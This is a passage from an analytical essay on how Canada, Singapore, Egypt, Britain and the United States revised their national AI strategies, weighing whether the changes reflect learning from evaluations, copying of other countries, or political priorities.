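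The evaluators' three recommendations are a stricter test of whether the government learned than their findings are, and none was about adoption. They told the ministry to coordinate its AI programmes better, apply the lessons of the delayed computing project to future ones, and consider funding CIFAR's international work. On coordination, the government promises in AI for All to "assess the full continuum of innovation programs" and to organise projects around national missions, starting with C$200 million for health. On computing, it promises a supercomputer by 2031 but doesn't say what it will do differently this time. It devotes a pillar of the strategy to international partnerships but works through trade diplomacy and a technology alliance with Germany, not through CIFAR. The government acted on what the evaluators said about the country but did much less about what they said about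 the ministry.

### What the consultation could teach

ISED also consulted the public from 1 to 31 October 2025. Its *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports more than 11,300 respondents, who gave about 64,600 answers to 26 questions. About 83 percent responded as individuals. ISED calls the consultation the largest in its history. The minister's task force also delivered 32 reports.

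ISED used software to analyse the answers instead of having officials read them all in the usual way. Survey software first picked out keywords, topics and sentiment. Language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes, in what ISED calls a classification pipeline. Staff checked the results at several stages and aimed to have at least 90 percent of the answers sorted successfully. ISED also took parts of its published summary straight from the models' output. It says this process saved months.

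Scassa, a law professor who follows Canadian AI policy, credited the ministry with being open about its use of AI in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. But BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, points out in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* that ISED did not publish its prompts or explain how it measured success. Even at 90 percent accuracy, the models could have misfiled about 6,500 answers. The summary also contains hardly any numbers on opinions, so readers can't tell whether a view that respondents "strongly emphasized" came from thousands of people or from dozens.

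ISED did publish the raw answers, so BetaKit could count keywords in them. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6 percent of the entries and words about harms in 34.6 percent. Environmental harm came up in 27 percent and productivity in 21 percent. Keyword counts are crude, since someone who writes "privacy" may be worried or may be praising a product. But the results suggest that the public was about as concerned with harm as with growth, while the government's headline target is about adoption.

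A more basic weakness of the consultation as evidence of learning is that none of its 26 questions were about what the earlier strategies had achieved or where they had gone wrong. Officials asked how Canada could get "more and stronger AI industrial champions", but not whether backing champions was a good idea. Before anyone replied, the ministry had named adoption, champions, sovereign infrastructure, and trust and skills as its focus areas, and all of them became parts of the strategy. The replies could not easily have changed this direction, though they could have changed the details. Some proposals, such as certification for AI systems and literacy programmes in libraries, do appear in the final text.

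### The act that lapsed

In June 2022, the Canadian government launched the second phase of its strategy and proposed an accompanying law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of a larger bill, C-27. The act would have placed duties on the companies behind "high-impact" AI systems. It never came to a final vote and lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

The government has not revived the failed act. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, points instead to laws that already apply to AI, such as the Copyright Act and the Criminal Code, and to planned laws on consumer privacy and online safety. It also reports 46 signatories to a voluntary code for developers and managers of advanced generative AI. The Cultural Policy Hub at OCAD University in Toronto reads AI for All as an attempt to fill the gaps left by the 2017 strategy and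 the act.

That reading is plausible, but the official texts don't directly support it. The government doesn't name a fault in the act, so nobody can check whether the narrower laws fix it. The end of a parliamentary session is also not evidence about how to regulate AI. Ministers may have concluded that one broad act was the wrong tool, or they may have preferred not to fight over it again. Neither motive would show whether the decision responded to evidence about risk.

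### Singapore: from projects to systems

Smart Nation Singapore's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the country's first, came out in 2019. The government chose five National AI Projects, in freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, personalised education and border clearance. It also invested in what it called enablers, such as talent and data. The digital ministry, MDDI, wrote in *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential*, its announcement of the second strategy, that the projects had been meant to demonstrate that AI was useful.

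The second strategy followed in December 2023, after what an official recalled in Ethos' *AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World* (2025), a civil service journal, as 300 engagements with academics, companies and governments at home and abroad. In its entry for the OECD policy database, the government lists three changes of approach:

- *From opportunity to necessity.* People have to know AI, and not just regard it as good to have. Singapore needs skilled users as well as technical experts.
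- *From local to global.* Singaporean firms and researchers should aim to lead the world and produce work that other countries value.
- *From projects to systems.* Singapore has to "move beyond flagship National AI Projects" and build up resources and capabilities across the whole economy.

The last of these looks most like a lesson from experience, because it implies that five separate projects, however good, could not spread AI through an economy. That is plausible, since successful pilots can fail to spread. But the reasons in the government's entry all concern outside developments, not how the five projects had turned out. AI had become more powerful and easier to use, and people worried more about its safety. Talent and computing resources were scarce, and other small countries were moving quickly to attract them.

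The government did not formally cancel the projects. The 2023 announcement refers back to the work in education, healthcare, and safety and security. JST, a Japanese research agency, cites freight planning and municipal services as its examples of the targeted approach that Singapore was leaving behind. None of the 15 actions in the government's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* is one of the five projects. Ministries could continue the projects, but the strategy was no longer organised around them. If the projects were meant to demonstrate AI, they may have served that purpose, in which case moving on was the next planned step rather than the correction of a mistake.

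Singapore's better evidence is the update to its 2023 strategy that the government published in May 2026. The update is strictly a third generation, although the vision and the ten enablers stayed the same. The minister writes that it incorporates "insights from implementing NAIS 2.0", Singapore's name for the second strategy. For each enabler, the government sets out where it started, what has changed since and what it will do next.

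Under "industry", for example, the starting point in 2023 was that companies tended to run small AI projects. The government responded by encouraging AI centres of excellence, specialist teams inside companies or serving a whole sector. More than 70 leading companies have since set one up. The sector centre for manufacturing has supported close to 30 firms and built shared models, such as one that predicts when rotating machinery needs maintenance, so that factories don't each have to build their own. The government now says it can aim higher, and is launching national AI Missions in advanced manufacturing, financial services, connectivity and healthcare, which together made up about 40 percent of the economy in 2025. A separate programme is meant to help 10,000 enterprises move beyond experimenting with AI over three years.

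The Missions partly undo the shift of 2023, when Singapore moved from five chosen projects to a system covering everything. Within three years it was choosing priority fields again, and two of them, healthcare and the movement of goods, were among the original five. The Missions are much larger than the projects were, and the government wants them to change whole sectors. This could be a good example of learning if officials found that a system without focal points lacked direction, but they don't say so. MDDI's factsheet, *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy*, says the refreshed priorities reflect an assessment of what "the next bound of AI development requires", which is a judgement about the future.

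The most convincing lesson in the update is a small one from Singapore's company regulator, which built a system called CLAIR to scan financial statements for possible disclosure problems. Its staff found in practice that generative AI was too unpredictable for them to judge the system by accuracy alone, so they adopted new measures based on consistency and regulatory compliance. Most of the update is less informative because it counts activity, such as the 31,000 custom chatbots that public officers have built and the 165 start-ups in accelerator programmes. It also reports "significant progress" on all ten enablers, which leaves little to learn from.

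### Grading the changes

The table applies the test to the main changes in both countries and adds Hall's orders of change.

| Change | Shortcoming named | Evidence from before the decision | Matching remedy | Hall's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada 2021–22: money for commercialisation | Yes | No, the evaluation came later | Yes | Second |
| Canada 2026: adoption becomes the main goal | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Third |
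| Canada 2026: literacy and certification | Yes | Yes, from an international survey | Yes | Second |
| Canada 2026: more CIFAR chairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | First |
| Canada 2026: C$700 million more for firms' computing costs | Yes | Of the need, not of the fund's results | Yes | First |
| Canada 2026: narrower laws in place of the AI act | No | No | Cannot tell | Second |
| Singapore 2023: opportunity to necessity | No | Of new technology only | Yes | Second |
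| Singapore 2023: local to global | No | Of competition only | Yes | Third at most |
| Singapore 2023: projects to systems | Implied | None on the projects | Yes | Second |
| Singapore 2026: national AI Missions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Second |

Some of these grades are debatable. The turn to adoption counts as third-order because strong research was the goal in 2017 and now serves a wider one. But the change took two steps, and the second phase already included adoption, so someone who compares only the 2022 and 2026 strategies could call it a reordering of existing goals. Singapore's shift from local to global is also smaller than the slogan suggests, since the 2019 strategy already described the country as a future global hub for developing and testing AI.

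The increase in CIFAR chairs is the clearest example of a government learning from experience, in this case from success, but it gets the least attention. In ISED's survey, 61 percent of chair holders said they had considered a position abroad before accepting, and 42 percent said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. The evaluators also had figures showing that Canada's share of elite researchers was shrinking. The government responded by expanding a programme that seemed to be working.

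Canada's decision to expand its Compute Access Fund was reasonable, but it wasn't based on experience with the fund. According to ISED's briefing note, the government announced the first C$66 million from the C$300 million fund on 12 May 2026, for 44 projects by small firms. Just over three weeks later it added C$700 million. The government had good evidence that firms lacked affordable computing power, but it can't have had any evidence that the fund was a good way to provide it, because the first projects had barely begun.

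Canada's 2026 strategy therefore supports the learning view fairly well, while its 2021 budget and Singapore's 2023 strategy support it only weakly. Singapore's officials may have learned more than they published, for instance from the 300 engagements before the 2023 strategy.

### Objections to the learning view

Critics of AI for All objected to what it left out. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reports that opposition Conservatives and independent experts found it "very short on details". Another press report, *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*, reports that unions fault it for offering nothing to workers whose jobs AI may threaten, and that experts criticise the lack of intellectual property reform. The argument is that a government that had learned from its earlier programmes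 would have produced a more precise plan.

The complaint is partly unfair, because the strategy does set end dates for its main targets, such as 2031 for the supercomputer and 2034 for adoption. The government also promises to have Statistics Canada track how AI affects the labour market. But the strategy forecasts up to 250,000 new jobs from AI adoption by 2031 without estimating how many jobs will disappear, and its diagram of the path to AI literacy mentions in passing that entry-level roles are shrinking. The missing interim dates matter more to the view that governments learned from experience. ISED's evaluators could show that the computing project was late only because the original plan had a completion date for each of its nine steps. The new strategy sets end dates as late as 2034 with no dates in between, so the next evaluators will have much less to check progress against.

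A second objection concerns who chose the lessons. ISED's audit and evaluation branch evaluated ISED's own strategy. It held 38 interviews, all with ministry managers, leaders of funded organisations, holders of CIFAR chairs or members of the strategy's committees. Unsurprisingly, they almost all agreed that public funding was important. The surveys went to people who had benefited, and only 20 percent of Amii's industry partners replied. Nobody interviewed firms that had considered the programme and stayed away, although they could have said the most about weak adoption.

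The task force had a similar bias. Its members included a CIFAR chair holder at Amii, the vice-chair of the alliance that ran the late computing project, and the chief AI officer of Cohere, the Toronto company whose language models the government presents in AI for All as a national asset. Their knowledge of the field made the task force better informed, but they were unlikely to conclude that the money should have gone to other organizations.

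This objection holds only in part. The evaluators published the delays, the falling rankings and the poor coordination, which an evaluation written to please the ministry would have left out. They also based their most important findings on outside figures from Statistics Canada and the Paulson Institute, not on what grant holders said. But the insiders probably narrowed the range of possible conclusions. They considered how to improve each programme and add to it, but not whether Canada would have done better to spend less on research from the start and more on helping firms to use AI.

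The third objection is that experience was not the real motive. On this view, the Canadian government disliked how Canada ranked against other countries and feared dependence on the United States, then used the adoption figures to justify what it already wanted. The text gives this some support. In it, the government compares Canada with the Nordic countries, Germany and France, and names France, Japan and the United States as examples to follow when it argues for buying shares in the best Canadian technology companies.

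The adoption figures from Germany and France show how far behind Canada is, but not what it should do about it. The shareholdings are a model for policy, and the case for them is mixed. The new C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund looks like learning because it responds to a documented problem. In ISED's survey of its industry clusters, 53 percent of the project leaders who replied named access to venture capital as a barrier, more than named any other. The shareholdings look more like copying, because the government cites France and Japan without discussing how well state shareholdings have worked there or whether they would work in Canada.

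Canada's emphasis on sovereignty is harder to classify. The government put the word in the title of its computing strategy in December 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, and the evaluators later listed reliance on foreign cloud platforms among the problems they found. So the concern was not new in 2026. But the new plans include proposed partnerships for 850 megawatts of data centre capacity by 2030, far more than an evaluation of research grants could have recommended. Plans on that scale rest on a judgement about how far Canada can rely on foreign companies and governments. If events changed ministers' minds about that, they learned from trade and diplomacy, not from the first AI strategy.

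Singapore's reasons were similar. In 2023, its government wrote that other small countries were moving quickly to attract AI investment and talent. It may have been studying what worked for those countries, or it may only have been trying to keep up.

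## The view that governments copied one another

Canada's and Singapore's governments both watched their rivals while revising their strategies, and people who think governments mostly copied one another see this as typical. They point to how similar the strategies are, and to the rankings, handbooks and consultants that spread ideas between ministries.

### How alike the strategies are

Faveri and Bhasin counted about 95 national strategies and analysed the text of 74 of them, along with three regional ones from the African Union, the European Union, and the Nordic and Baltic countries. They turned recurring ideas into codes and sorted these into goals (what a government wants), approaches (how it means to get there) and principles (the values it promises to respect). Broad codes, such as supporting national AI research, included narrower ones, such as training more graduate students. The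 researchers then reread the strategies, copied out each passage that matched a code, and gave each strategy a 1 for every code it contained and a 0 for the rest. Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, got a 1 for supporting research partly because the government promised training grants.

Of the 74 strategies, 71 support research, 68 call for ethical use of AI, 61 aim to build the country's capacity and 59 aim to make it a leader in AI. Only 23 include human rights among their goals and 15 include national security, though some governments may cover security in separate defence strategies. Fewer than 35 mention human dignity, or diversity and inclusion, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that research and ethics have become baseline expectations. They also warn of ethics washing, in which governments use the same ethical language without committing to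 much.

The method probably exaggerates how similar the strategies are. A code records only that a subject comes up, so one sentence about research counts as much as a billion-dollar programme. Faveri and Bhasin also left out strategies they could not get in English, including those of Argentina, Chile and Colombia. A government that publishes in English is probably writing partly for foreign readers and may use more of the standard international vocabulary.

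National strategies may resemble one another because governments drew on the same regional strategy. African strategies match their regional strategy most closely, with only two national goals missing from the African Union's text. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that many African governments used that text as a template because they have few people who can write AI policy. Governments in the European Union share the EU's economic and regulatory aims but say less about diversity and inclusion. The Nordic and Baltic countries share broad values with their regional strategy, but many of their goals don't appear in it.

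Kenya could plausibly have copied the African Union's strategy, since the union adopted it in July 2024 and Kenya's own came out in 2025. Egypt can't have done so in its first strategy, which dates from 2021. In that strategy, the Egyptian government planned to propose an African Union working group to write a common African strategy, and it later chaired the group. So some of the similarity probably comes from a member country influencing the union. Governments negotiating a regional strategy also tend to include their existing national policies.

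### Agreement is not convergence

Policy convergence means that policies become more alike over time, so a researcher has to measure how alike they were at two dates. A common measure is the standard deviation of a policy across countries, and a fall in it is called sigma-convergence. If three countries spend 1, 3 and 5 percent of their research budgets on AI in one year and 2, 3 and 4 percent a few years later, the average is still 3 percent, but the standard deviation has fallen and the countries have converged.

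For a yes/no item, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of strategies that include the item. It is zero when all strategies agree and peaks at 0.5 when half include the item. Ethical use appears in 68 of 74 strategies, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.27. Human rights appears in 23 of 74, which gives about 0.46, close to the maximum.

This measure does not always match Faveri and Bhasin's labels. They label the goal of AI leadership, which appears in 59 strategies, as convergence, and national security, which appears in 15, as divergence. But both have a spread of 0.40, because agreement on leaving something out lowers the spread as much as agreement on including it, and 59 governments include leadership while 59 leave out national security.

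The spread can also rise as more governments adopt an idea. If the share of strategies that include an item grows from 10 to 50 percent, the spread rises from 0.30 to 0.50, and it falls only once the share passes 50 percent. Governments could therefore copy one another for years while their strategies appeared to diverge.

More seriously, all these figures pool documents from 2017 to 2025, so they show how far governments agree but not whether they agree more than they used to. Faveri and Bhasin plotted how many strategies contained each code in each year and concluded that convergence accelerated after 2020. But their dataset has 18 strategies from 2019 and five from 2022. If 17 of the 18 had mentioned ethics in 2019 and all five had done so in 2022, the count would have dropped from 17 to 5 while the share rose from 94 to 100 percent. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem. They reasonably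 avoided percentages because one or two strategies could change the figure a lot in a year with so few, but the counts give little support to their claim of acceleration.

They also pool first strategies and revisions together. Suppose ten governments have each published two strategies, and three of the first strategies promise public computing power but nine of the second do. The spread falls from 0.46 to 0.30, which is clear convergence. A researcher who pools all 20 documents finds the promise in 12 and gets a spread of 0.49, which looks like almost complete disagreement.

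A better test would compare each country's first strategy with its own revision, using the same codes for both and only documents that serve the same purpose. It would measure the spread and count how many governments added each item and how many dropped it. It would also need codes for what changed. Faveri and Bhasin observe that newer strategies give more weight to computing power, sovereign data and safety, but their list has no codes for the first two and covers safety only in general terms. They suggest adding such codes in future work. Even then, the comparison would show only that strategies had converged, and Faveri and Bhasin leave the causes open. To find out whether copying was the reason, a researcher would have to check which earlier documents each government could have read, and whether it adopted their details or only their themes.

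Radu's work on revised strategies comes closer to this design but covers few countries: eight in the 2024 version, six in the 2025 version and four in the 2026 chapter. Radu asked whether the updates continued what she had earlier called hybrid governance, in which states share the steering of AI with private bodies, or showed "AI nationalism". The four governments' approaches were growing more alike, and they favoured innovation and soft law (guidelines and voluntary codes rather than binding rules).

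These four governments were among the first to revise their strategies, so they may already have had much in common. All eight governments on Radu's original list except Singapore belong to the OECD, whose members agreed on common AI principles in 2019. The European Union was writing a binding AI law in the same years, so soft law was not the only model available.

Radu's broader study of 25 countries at different income levels gives less support to the view that governments copied one another. All the governments faced the same issues, such as retraining workers and managing data, but chose different sets of solutions. Most emphasised research capacity and computing infrastructure, usually through partnerships with companies. Subsidies and tax credits for firms to use AI varied widely, as did attention to the environment. Most governments deferred to existing international standards, while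 a few wanted to lead in setting them. In Hall's terms, the goals are more alike than the tools. One would expect this pattern if governments had borrowed one another's agenda and then worked out the measures at home, but also if they had simply faced the same problems.

### How ideas travel

AI rankings give governments a reason to look abroad and show them which countries to look at. The World Bank's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Development on the Post COVID 19 Era* (2021), a review of national strategies, notes that countries ranking high in AI indexes have strategies, and it examines two early adopters more closely. A government that wants to rise in the rankings can easily conclude that it should have a strategy like those of the top countries.

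In the World Bank's more recent *AI readiness is a policy choice*, the economist Pierre Mandon describes a study that compared countries' scores on an International Monetary Fund index of AI preparedness with the scores expected from their economies. The study identified 24 overperformers, including Rwanda, Malaysia and Singapore. Mandon advises governments to study similar countries that do better than expected, and to adapt the logic behind their policies without copying the policies themselves. Singapore's approach, for example, depends on decades of trust between government and industry.

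The study also found that regulation and ethics did most to explain why countries overperformed. This finding needs some caution because regulation and ethics is one of the four things the index measures, so a country with better rules scores higher whether or not its firms and ministries use AI any better. Governments that treat the score as evidence of success will tend to copy whatever raises it.

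Handbooks and reviews spread ideas more directly. The SME Finance Forum's *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the World Bank's new handbook of the same title as offering poorer countries a framework for writing a strategy and a collection of emerging good practices, without prescribing either. The OECD is preparing an AI policy toolkit that will draw on the findings of a workshop organised with French and British government agencies, which its *AI governance in Africa* describes. Researchers who compare strategies can also help spread ideas between governments. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Global Landscape of National AI Strategies* (2026) reports that Radu had written a working paper on the subject for the World Bank Group.

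Consultants offer similar help for hire or through aid programmes. BCG's *Building Blocks for National AI Strategy and Implementation* describes the firm's partnership with a unit of Japan's aid agency that helps countries design national AI strategies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* draws on the institute's work with governments worldwide. Two governments that hire the same adviser may end up with similar strategies even if neither has read the other's.

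Rich countries also look to other countries for ideas. In *Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), the Dutch research institute Clingendael searched the strategies of Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore for practices that the Netherlands might use in its planned AI diplomacy strategy. This is close to what Rose meant by lesson-drawing, provided that Dutch officials also ask whether the practices would work in the Netherlands.

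### Sovereign AI and public computing power

Sovereign AI is worth tracing because it was marginal in the early strategies and is prominent in many of the new ones. Canada's government had a small computing project for researchers in 2021 and devoted a pillar to sovereign AI in 2026. Egypt's government left infrastructure plans out of its 2021 strategy and made infrastructure one of six pillars in 2025.

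The dates suggest that governments were responding to a common shock more than copying a leader. Canada's strategy for sovereign computing power, Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan and Egypt's second strategy all appeared within about two months, in December 2024 and January 2025. Britain planned to expand public AI computing power at least twentyfold by 2030, and Egypt wanted a domestic data centre and cloud services. The two governments could hardly have copied each other's final texts, which came out nine days apart. In April 2025 the European Commission followed with a plan for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. By then governments could see that the new AI models needed enormous computing power and that a few foreign companies controlled most of it.

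Governments also had different dependencies in mind. In its review of AI sovereignty strategies, Chatham House mentions European investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and worries in London, Brussels and Washington about Chinese technology. Economic growth was another common reason. Vietnam's government already had such ambitions in its 2021 strategy, before sovereign AI became a slogan.

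The term "sovereign AI" is easier to trace to a single source than the need it describes. *Generative AI-Making and State-Making* (Wang, 2025) takes its definition from a 2024 article by Nvidia, which sells most of the chips such projects need. A supplier with an obvious commercial interest thus helped give governments a common name for the problem. Ministers on several continents might have decided independently to build data centres, but they are unlikely to have all come up with the same phrase independently.

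Wang argues that political leaders who see sharp international competition over AI strengthen the state's ability to raise money, direct industry, coordinate research and gather information. On this account, states become more alike mainly because they all need these abilities for generative AI, not because they copy one another, and their aims still differ with their position in the world. Wang finds this pattern in the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore.

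However, all four governments were chosen because they had expanded state capacity. The comparison includes none that faced the same competition but did not expand, so it can't show how much of the expansion came from rivalry and how much from imitation. The two are also hard to separate in principle, since a minister who builds a data centre because a rival has one is both competing and copying.

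The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* reports that its researchers Ganesh Sitaraman and Karun Parek found four common approaches to public AI programmes, including investing, forming partnerships with companies and running AI resources directly. A government that copied the idea of a public AI programme would still have to choose among these approaches, and that choice could involve real analysis.

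### Egypt's two strategies

Egypt is an unusually good case because its government was open about its foreign sources. The *Egypt National AI Strategy* (2021), by the National Council for Artificial Intelligence, describes a survey of more than 30 foreign strategies and lists those of Estonia, India, Germany, Singapore and Lithuania among its references. The council wanted to learn from other countries while starting from Egypt's own needs, and it analysed the country's strengths and weaknesses. It promised that later versions would use the lessons of the first phase, which ran to the end of 2022.

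Between Egypt's first and second strategies, the OECD (2024) reviewed the country's AI policy against its own ten AI principles, as part of a programme meant to bring Egypt closer to OECD standards. The review included a gap analysis, comparisons with other countries and recommendations. Egypt's minister announced the second strategy in December 2024, and the National Council for Artificial Intelligence issued it on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence unveiled second edition of National AI Strategy*.

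Egypt's second strategy, the *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, names six countries whose experience guided it: Brazil, China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Officials picked Brazil partly because it too has a large population and a lot of data, and the Emirates because of location and culture. They scored each country out of 100 using 89 indicators from four international indexes. Egypt got 43.6, compared with 45.2 for Turkey and 89.1 for China. The government aims for 81.7 within five years and expects to rise from 52nd to 20th place in a global AI ranking.

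Egypt also based many of its targets on other countries' figures. The government wants more than 250 AI companies and cites the ranking's figures for Austria (195) and Ireland (221), which are near the edge of the top 20. It wants more than 10 percent of businesses to use AI, compared with 8.83 percent in Austria and 7.88 percent in Ireland. For its target of 30,000 AI experts, it cites Austria's 318 and Germany's 4,917, in proportion to population, but Germany's figure scaled up to Egypt's population comes to a little over 6,000. Officials put Egypt's current number at 1,401 in one place but write elsewhere that it should double to 30,000, which would mean about 15,000 today. It is hard to tell from these targets what Egypt needs or can manage.

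Three of the main goals began as other people's estimates, which are useful as targets only if somebody works out what the government would have to do to reach them. In 2021 the council quoted a forecast that AI would add US$42.7 billion to Egypt's economy in 2030, or 7.7 percent of GDP. In 2025 the 7.7 percent became a goal, though one passage applies it to the whole information technology sector, not to AI. Arab News' *Egypt unveils updated AI strategy to boost Middle East leadership by 2030* reported that Egypt wanted to exceed the US$42.7 billion. The other two goals, that AI tools should benefit 26 percent of the workforce and reach 36 percent of the public, refer to publications by the International Monetary Fund and the polling firm Ipsos.

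Egypt's plan for a national Arabic AI model is harder to judge. By the test used here, it is undecided but leans towards copying. The government cites Falcon, a model built by an Abu Dhabi institute, and Middle East AI News' *Egyptian president launches 2025-2030 National AI Strategy* points out that Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had already delivered national models. Egypt had some reason of its own to want one. Its engineers had built a system that recognises Egyptian Arabic speech with 94.1 percent accuracy, and courts had used it to produce minutes. But when officials present the plan, they describe what a national model could do without explaining why Egypt should build its own rather than adapt a neighbour's.

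The data centre looks more like learning. In 2021 the council complained that no major cloud company had a data centre in Egypt, so rules against sending data abroad slowed the use of AI, and that universities lacked computing power. In 2025 the government planned a domestic data centre, more supercomputers and cloud services. These plans addressed the problems raised in 2021, although other governments were making similar plans at the same time.

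The promised lessons from the first phase are less evident. The government's account of its work since 2019 lists new faculties, training programmes and a computer with 68 specialised AI chips, but doesn't compare them with the targets of 2021, such as ten pilot projects a year in government. The government also seems to have copied its own earlier work, as much of the analysis of strengths and weaknesses is almost word for word the same as in the first strategy. Officials again worry about poor data and losing researchers abroad. These concerns may still be accurate, but a fresh assessment after four years would probably have changed more of the analysis.

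In August 2026, Egypt submitted a paper for a meeting of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations' telecommunications agency, explaining how it wrote its second national AI strategy (ITU, *Egypt National AI Strategy, 2nd Edition (2025-2030)*, 2026). Other governments may borrow the framework, which Egypt assembled from four indexes.

### When borrowing is learning

One reply from defenders of the learning view is that the strategies are alike because ChatGPT and the chip shortage reached every government at once, and because the same advisers worked for many of them. The shared shocks explain the turn to computing power well, but shared advisers are a weaker defence. They could make strategies alike without any government copying another, but the strategies would still not be independent of one another, which is Galton's problem. Adopting a consultant's framework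 without checking it against local conditions is no better than copying a neighbour's.

The other reply, that informed borrowing is itself a kind of learning, is right, and Rose's account of lesson-drawing depends on it. The Egyptian officials who chose Brazil for its resemblance to Egypt did part of what Rose asks for. They would also have needed to explain why a Brazilian programme succeeded and whether Egypt has the same conditions. For most of the borrowed items in these strategies, the published evidence includes no such explanation. Officials may have worked one out in private, but when a government borrows a target from Austria without saying how Austria reached it, later officials have no reasoning to check.

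## The view that revisions followed political priorities: the United Kingdom and the United States

Britain's Labour government and Donald Trump's second administration each published an AI plan about six months after taking office, without first publishing an assessment of the policy it was replacing. These are the best cases for the view that politics drives the revisions. On this view, governments revise their strategies because a new party has promises to keep, rival states seem to be pulling ahead, or ministers want to build up an industry, and the results of the last strategy matter little.

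### The argument about AI nationalism

The investor Ian Hogarth, who later chaired Britain's taskforce on AI safety, popularised the phrase "AI nationalism" in a 2018 essay. He expected governments to treat AI companies as national assets and compete over them. The AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), a collection of essays from a New York research group critical of big technology companies, develops a similar idea for the United States, the European Union, India, Britain, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

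A collection of essays summarised by Amba Kak examines industrial policy, which here means the spending, investment and regulation that governments use to promote their AI industries. Kak argues that governments mainly want geopolitical leverage and economic advantage, and hide these aims behind vague talk of AI for social good. They compare themselves with rivals on narrow measures such as patents, cited papers and readiness rankings, and these comparisons influence where public money goes. But a few companies, most of them American, control the chips, the cloud services and much of the data, so spending meant to make a country independent tends to go to these same companies.

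On this account, rivalry also weakens regulation, because governments are reluctant to restrict AI companies they see as security assets. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that strict rules for the most general models would stop Europe from competing. Start-ups such as France's Mistral had reportedly pressed them to make this argument, and in February 2024 Microsoft bought a minority stake in Mistral.

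Matt Davies, who wrote the chapter on Britain, adds political instability to the explanation. Between the 2010 election and late 2023, Britain had 11 growth plans or industrial strategies under nine business secretaries and seven chancellors. Davies thinks ministers kept asking how Britain could do well in a global race but rarely asked what an AI industry was for. He reads their boasts as a sign of anxiety. Without DeepMind, which Google owns, Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers falls from 7.2 to 1.9 percent. Britain also had only 1.4 percent of the world's computing capacity and ranked tenth, down from third in 2005.

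The essays came out in March 2024, before the British and American plans of 2025, so those plans are a fair test of the argument. It predicts more public support for companies, more talk of national champions and little new regulation, whichever party wins. Both plans broadly fit. But the rivalry existed before the strategies were revised. British ministers called their country an AI superpower in 2021, and a different party promised to make it one in 2025. Rivalry can explain why both strategies exist and sound alike, but it can explain why the second differs from the first only if it grew much stronger in between. It probably did after ChatGPT, but the essays provide no way to separate the effect of stronger rivalry from the effect of the technology itself.

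Antoine and Chalmers found groups of similar strategies that cut across blocs, which also counts against the argument. Germany, for example, shares a group with Saudi Arabia. If rivalry between blocs had dictated what governments wrote, allies' strategies should be more alike.

### Britain's ten-year strategy

The Office for AI, a unit shared by two ministries, wrote the UK's *National AI Strategy* (2021) under a Conservative government. It was a ten-year plan to invest in people, data and computing power, spread AI to every sector and region, and govern it in a way that encouraged innovation. The AI Council, an independent group of experts, had called for such a strategy that January. In a survey the council ran with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, 81 percent of respondents saw significant barriers to recruiting and keeping top talent. In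 *Innovation and opportunity*, Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021) read the strategy mainly as a "signalling" document.

The Conservative government also made better arrangements for learning than most governments. At a March meeting of the AI Council (2021), an official presented ways of measuring Britain's strength in AI, and the minutes describe monitoring and evaluation as essential. In the strategy, ministers promised to publish indicators regularly and to change course if they fell short. Ten months later, in the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2022) action plan, officials listed dozens of activities but wrote that they were still developing ways to measure progress. They promised to update the plan every year.

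According to the OECD (2025), the strategy has been evaluated, but the results are not public. Labour's ministers may have seen the results, or the evaluation may have come too late for them to use.

By the time Labour won, the Conservatives had already dismantled much of what they had set up. They wound up the AI Council, the main adviser on their ten-year strategy, in 2023. They also absorbed the strategy's own office, the Office for AI, into a new science and technology ministry and turned their attention to AI safety.

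### Clifford's plan and what Labour kept

Within days of the July 2024 election, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, asked Matt Clifford for an AI plan. Clifford is a technology entrepreneur who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of high-risk research. The terms of reference for the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024) covered growth, adoption, public services and the new government's five "missions", but did not include a review of the 2021 strategy. Kyle told the UK Parliament, in *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), that his party's promises on jobs, growth and public services had "fundamentally shaped our approach to AI".

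Clifford's 50 recommendations became the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025. They include twenty times more public computing power by 2030, special zones where data centres get faster planning approval and better access to electricity, and at least five public datasets for AI researchers. His sources vary in quality. Several are official statistics, but the claim that AI assistants free up to 20 percent of an employee's time is based on interviews with business leaders. The estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030 comes from a consultancy's report on Google's impact in Britain.

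Clifford wanted the government to measure the shortage of AI skills because its last survey of the AI labour market dated from 2020. The Conservatives had relied on that survey in 2021. Ministers had promised regular indicators but had not replaced the survey in more than three years. Clifford recommended a new assessment, which the government agreed to publish and update regularly. This passes the test for learning and is some of the best evidence in the plan, though the lesson is modest.

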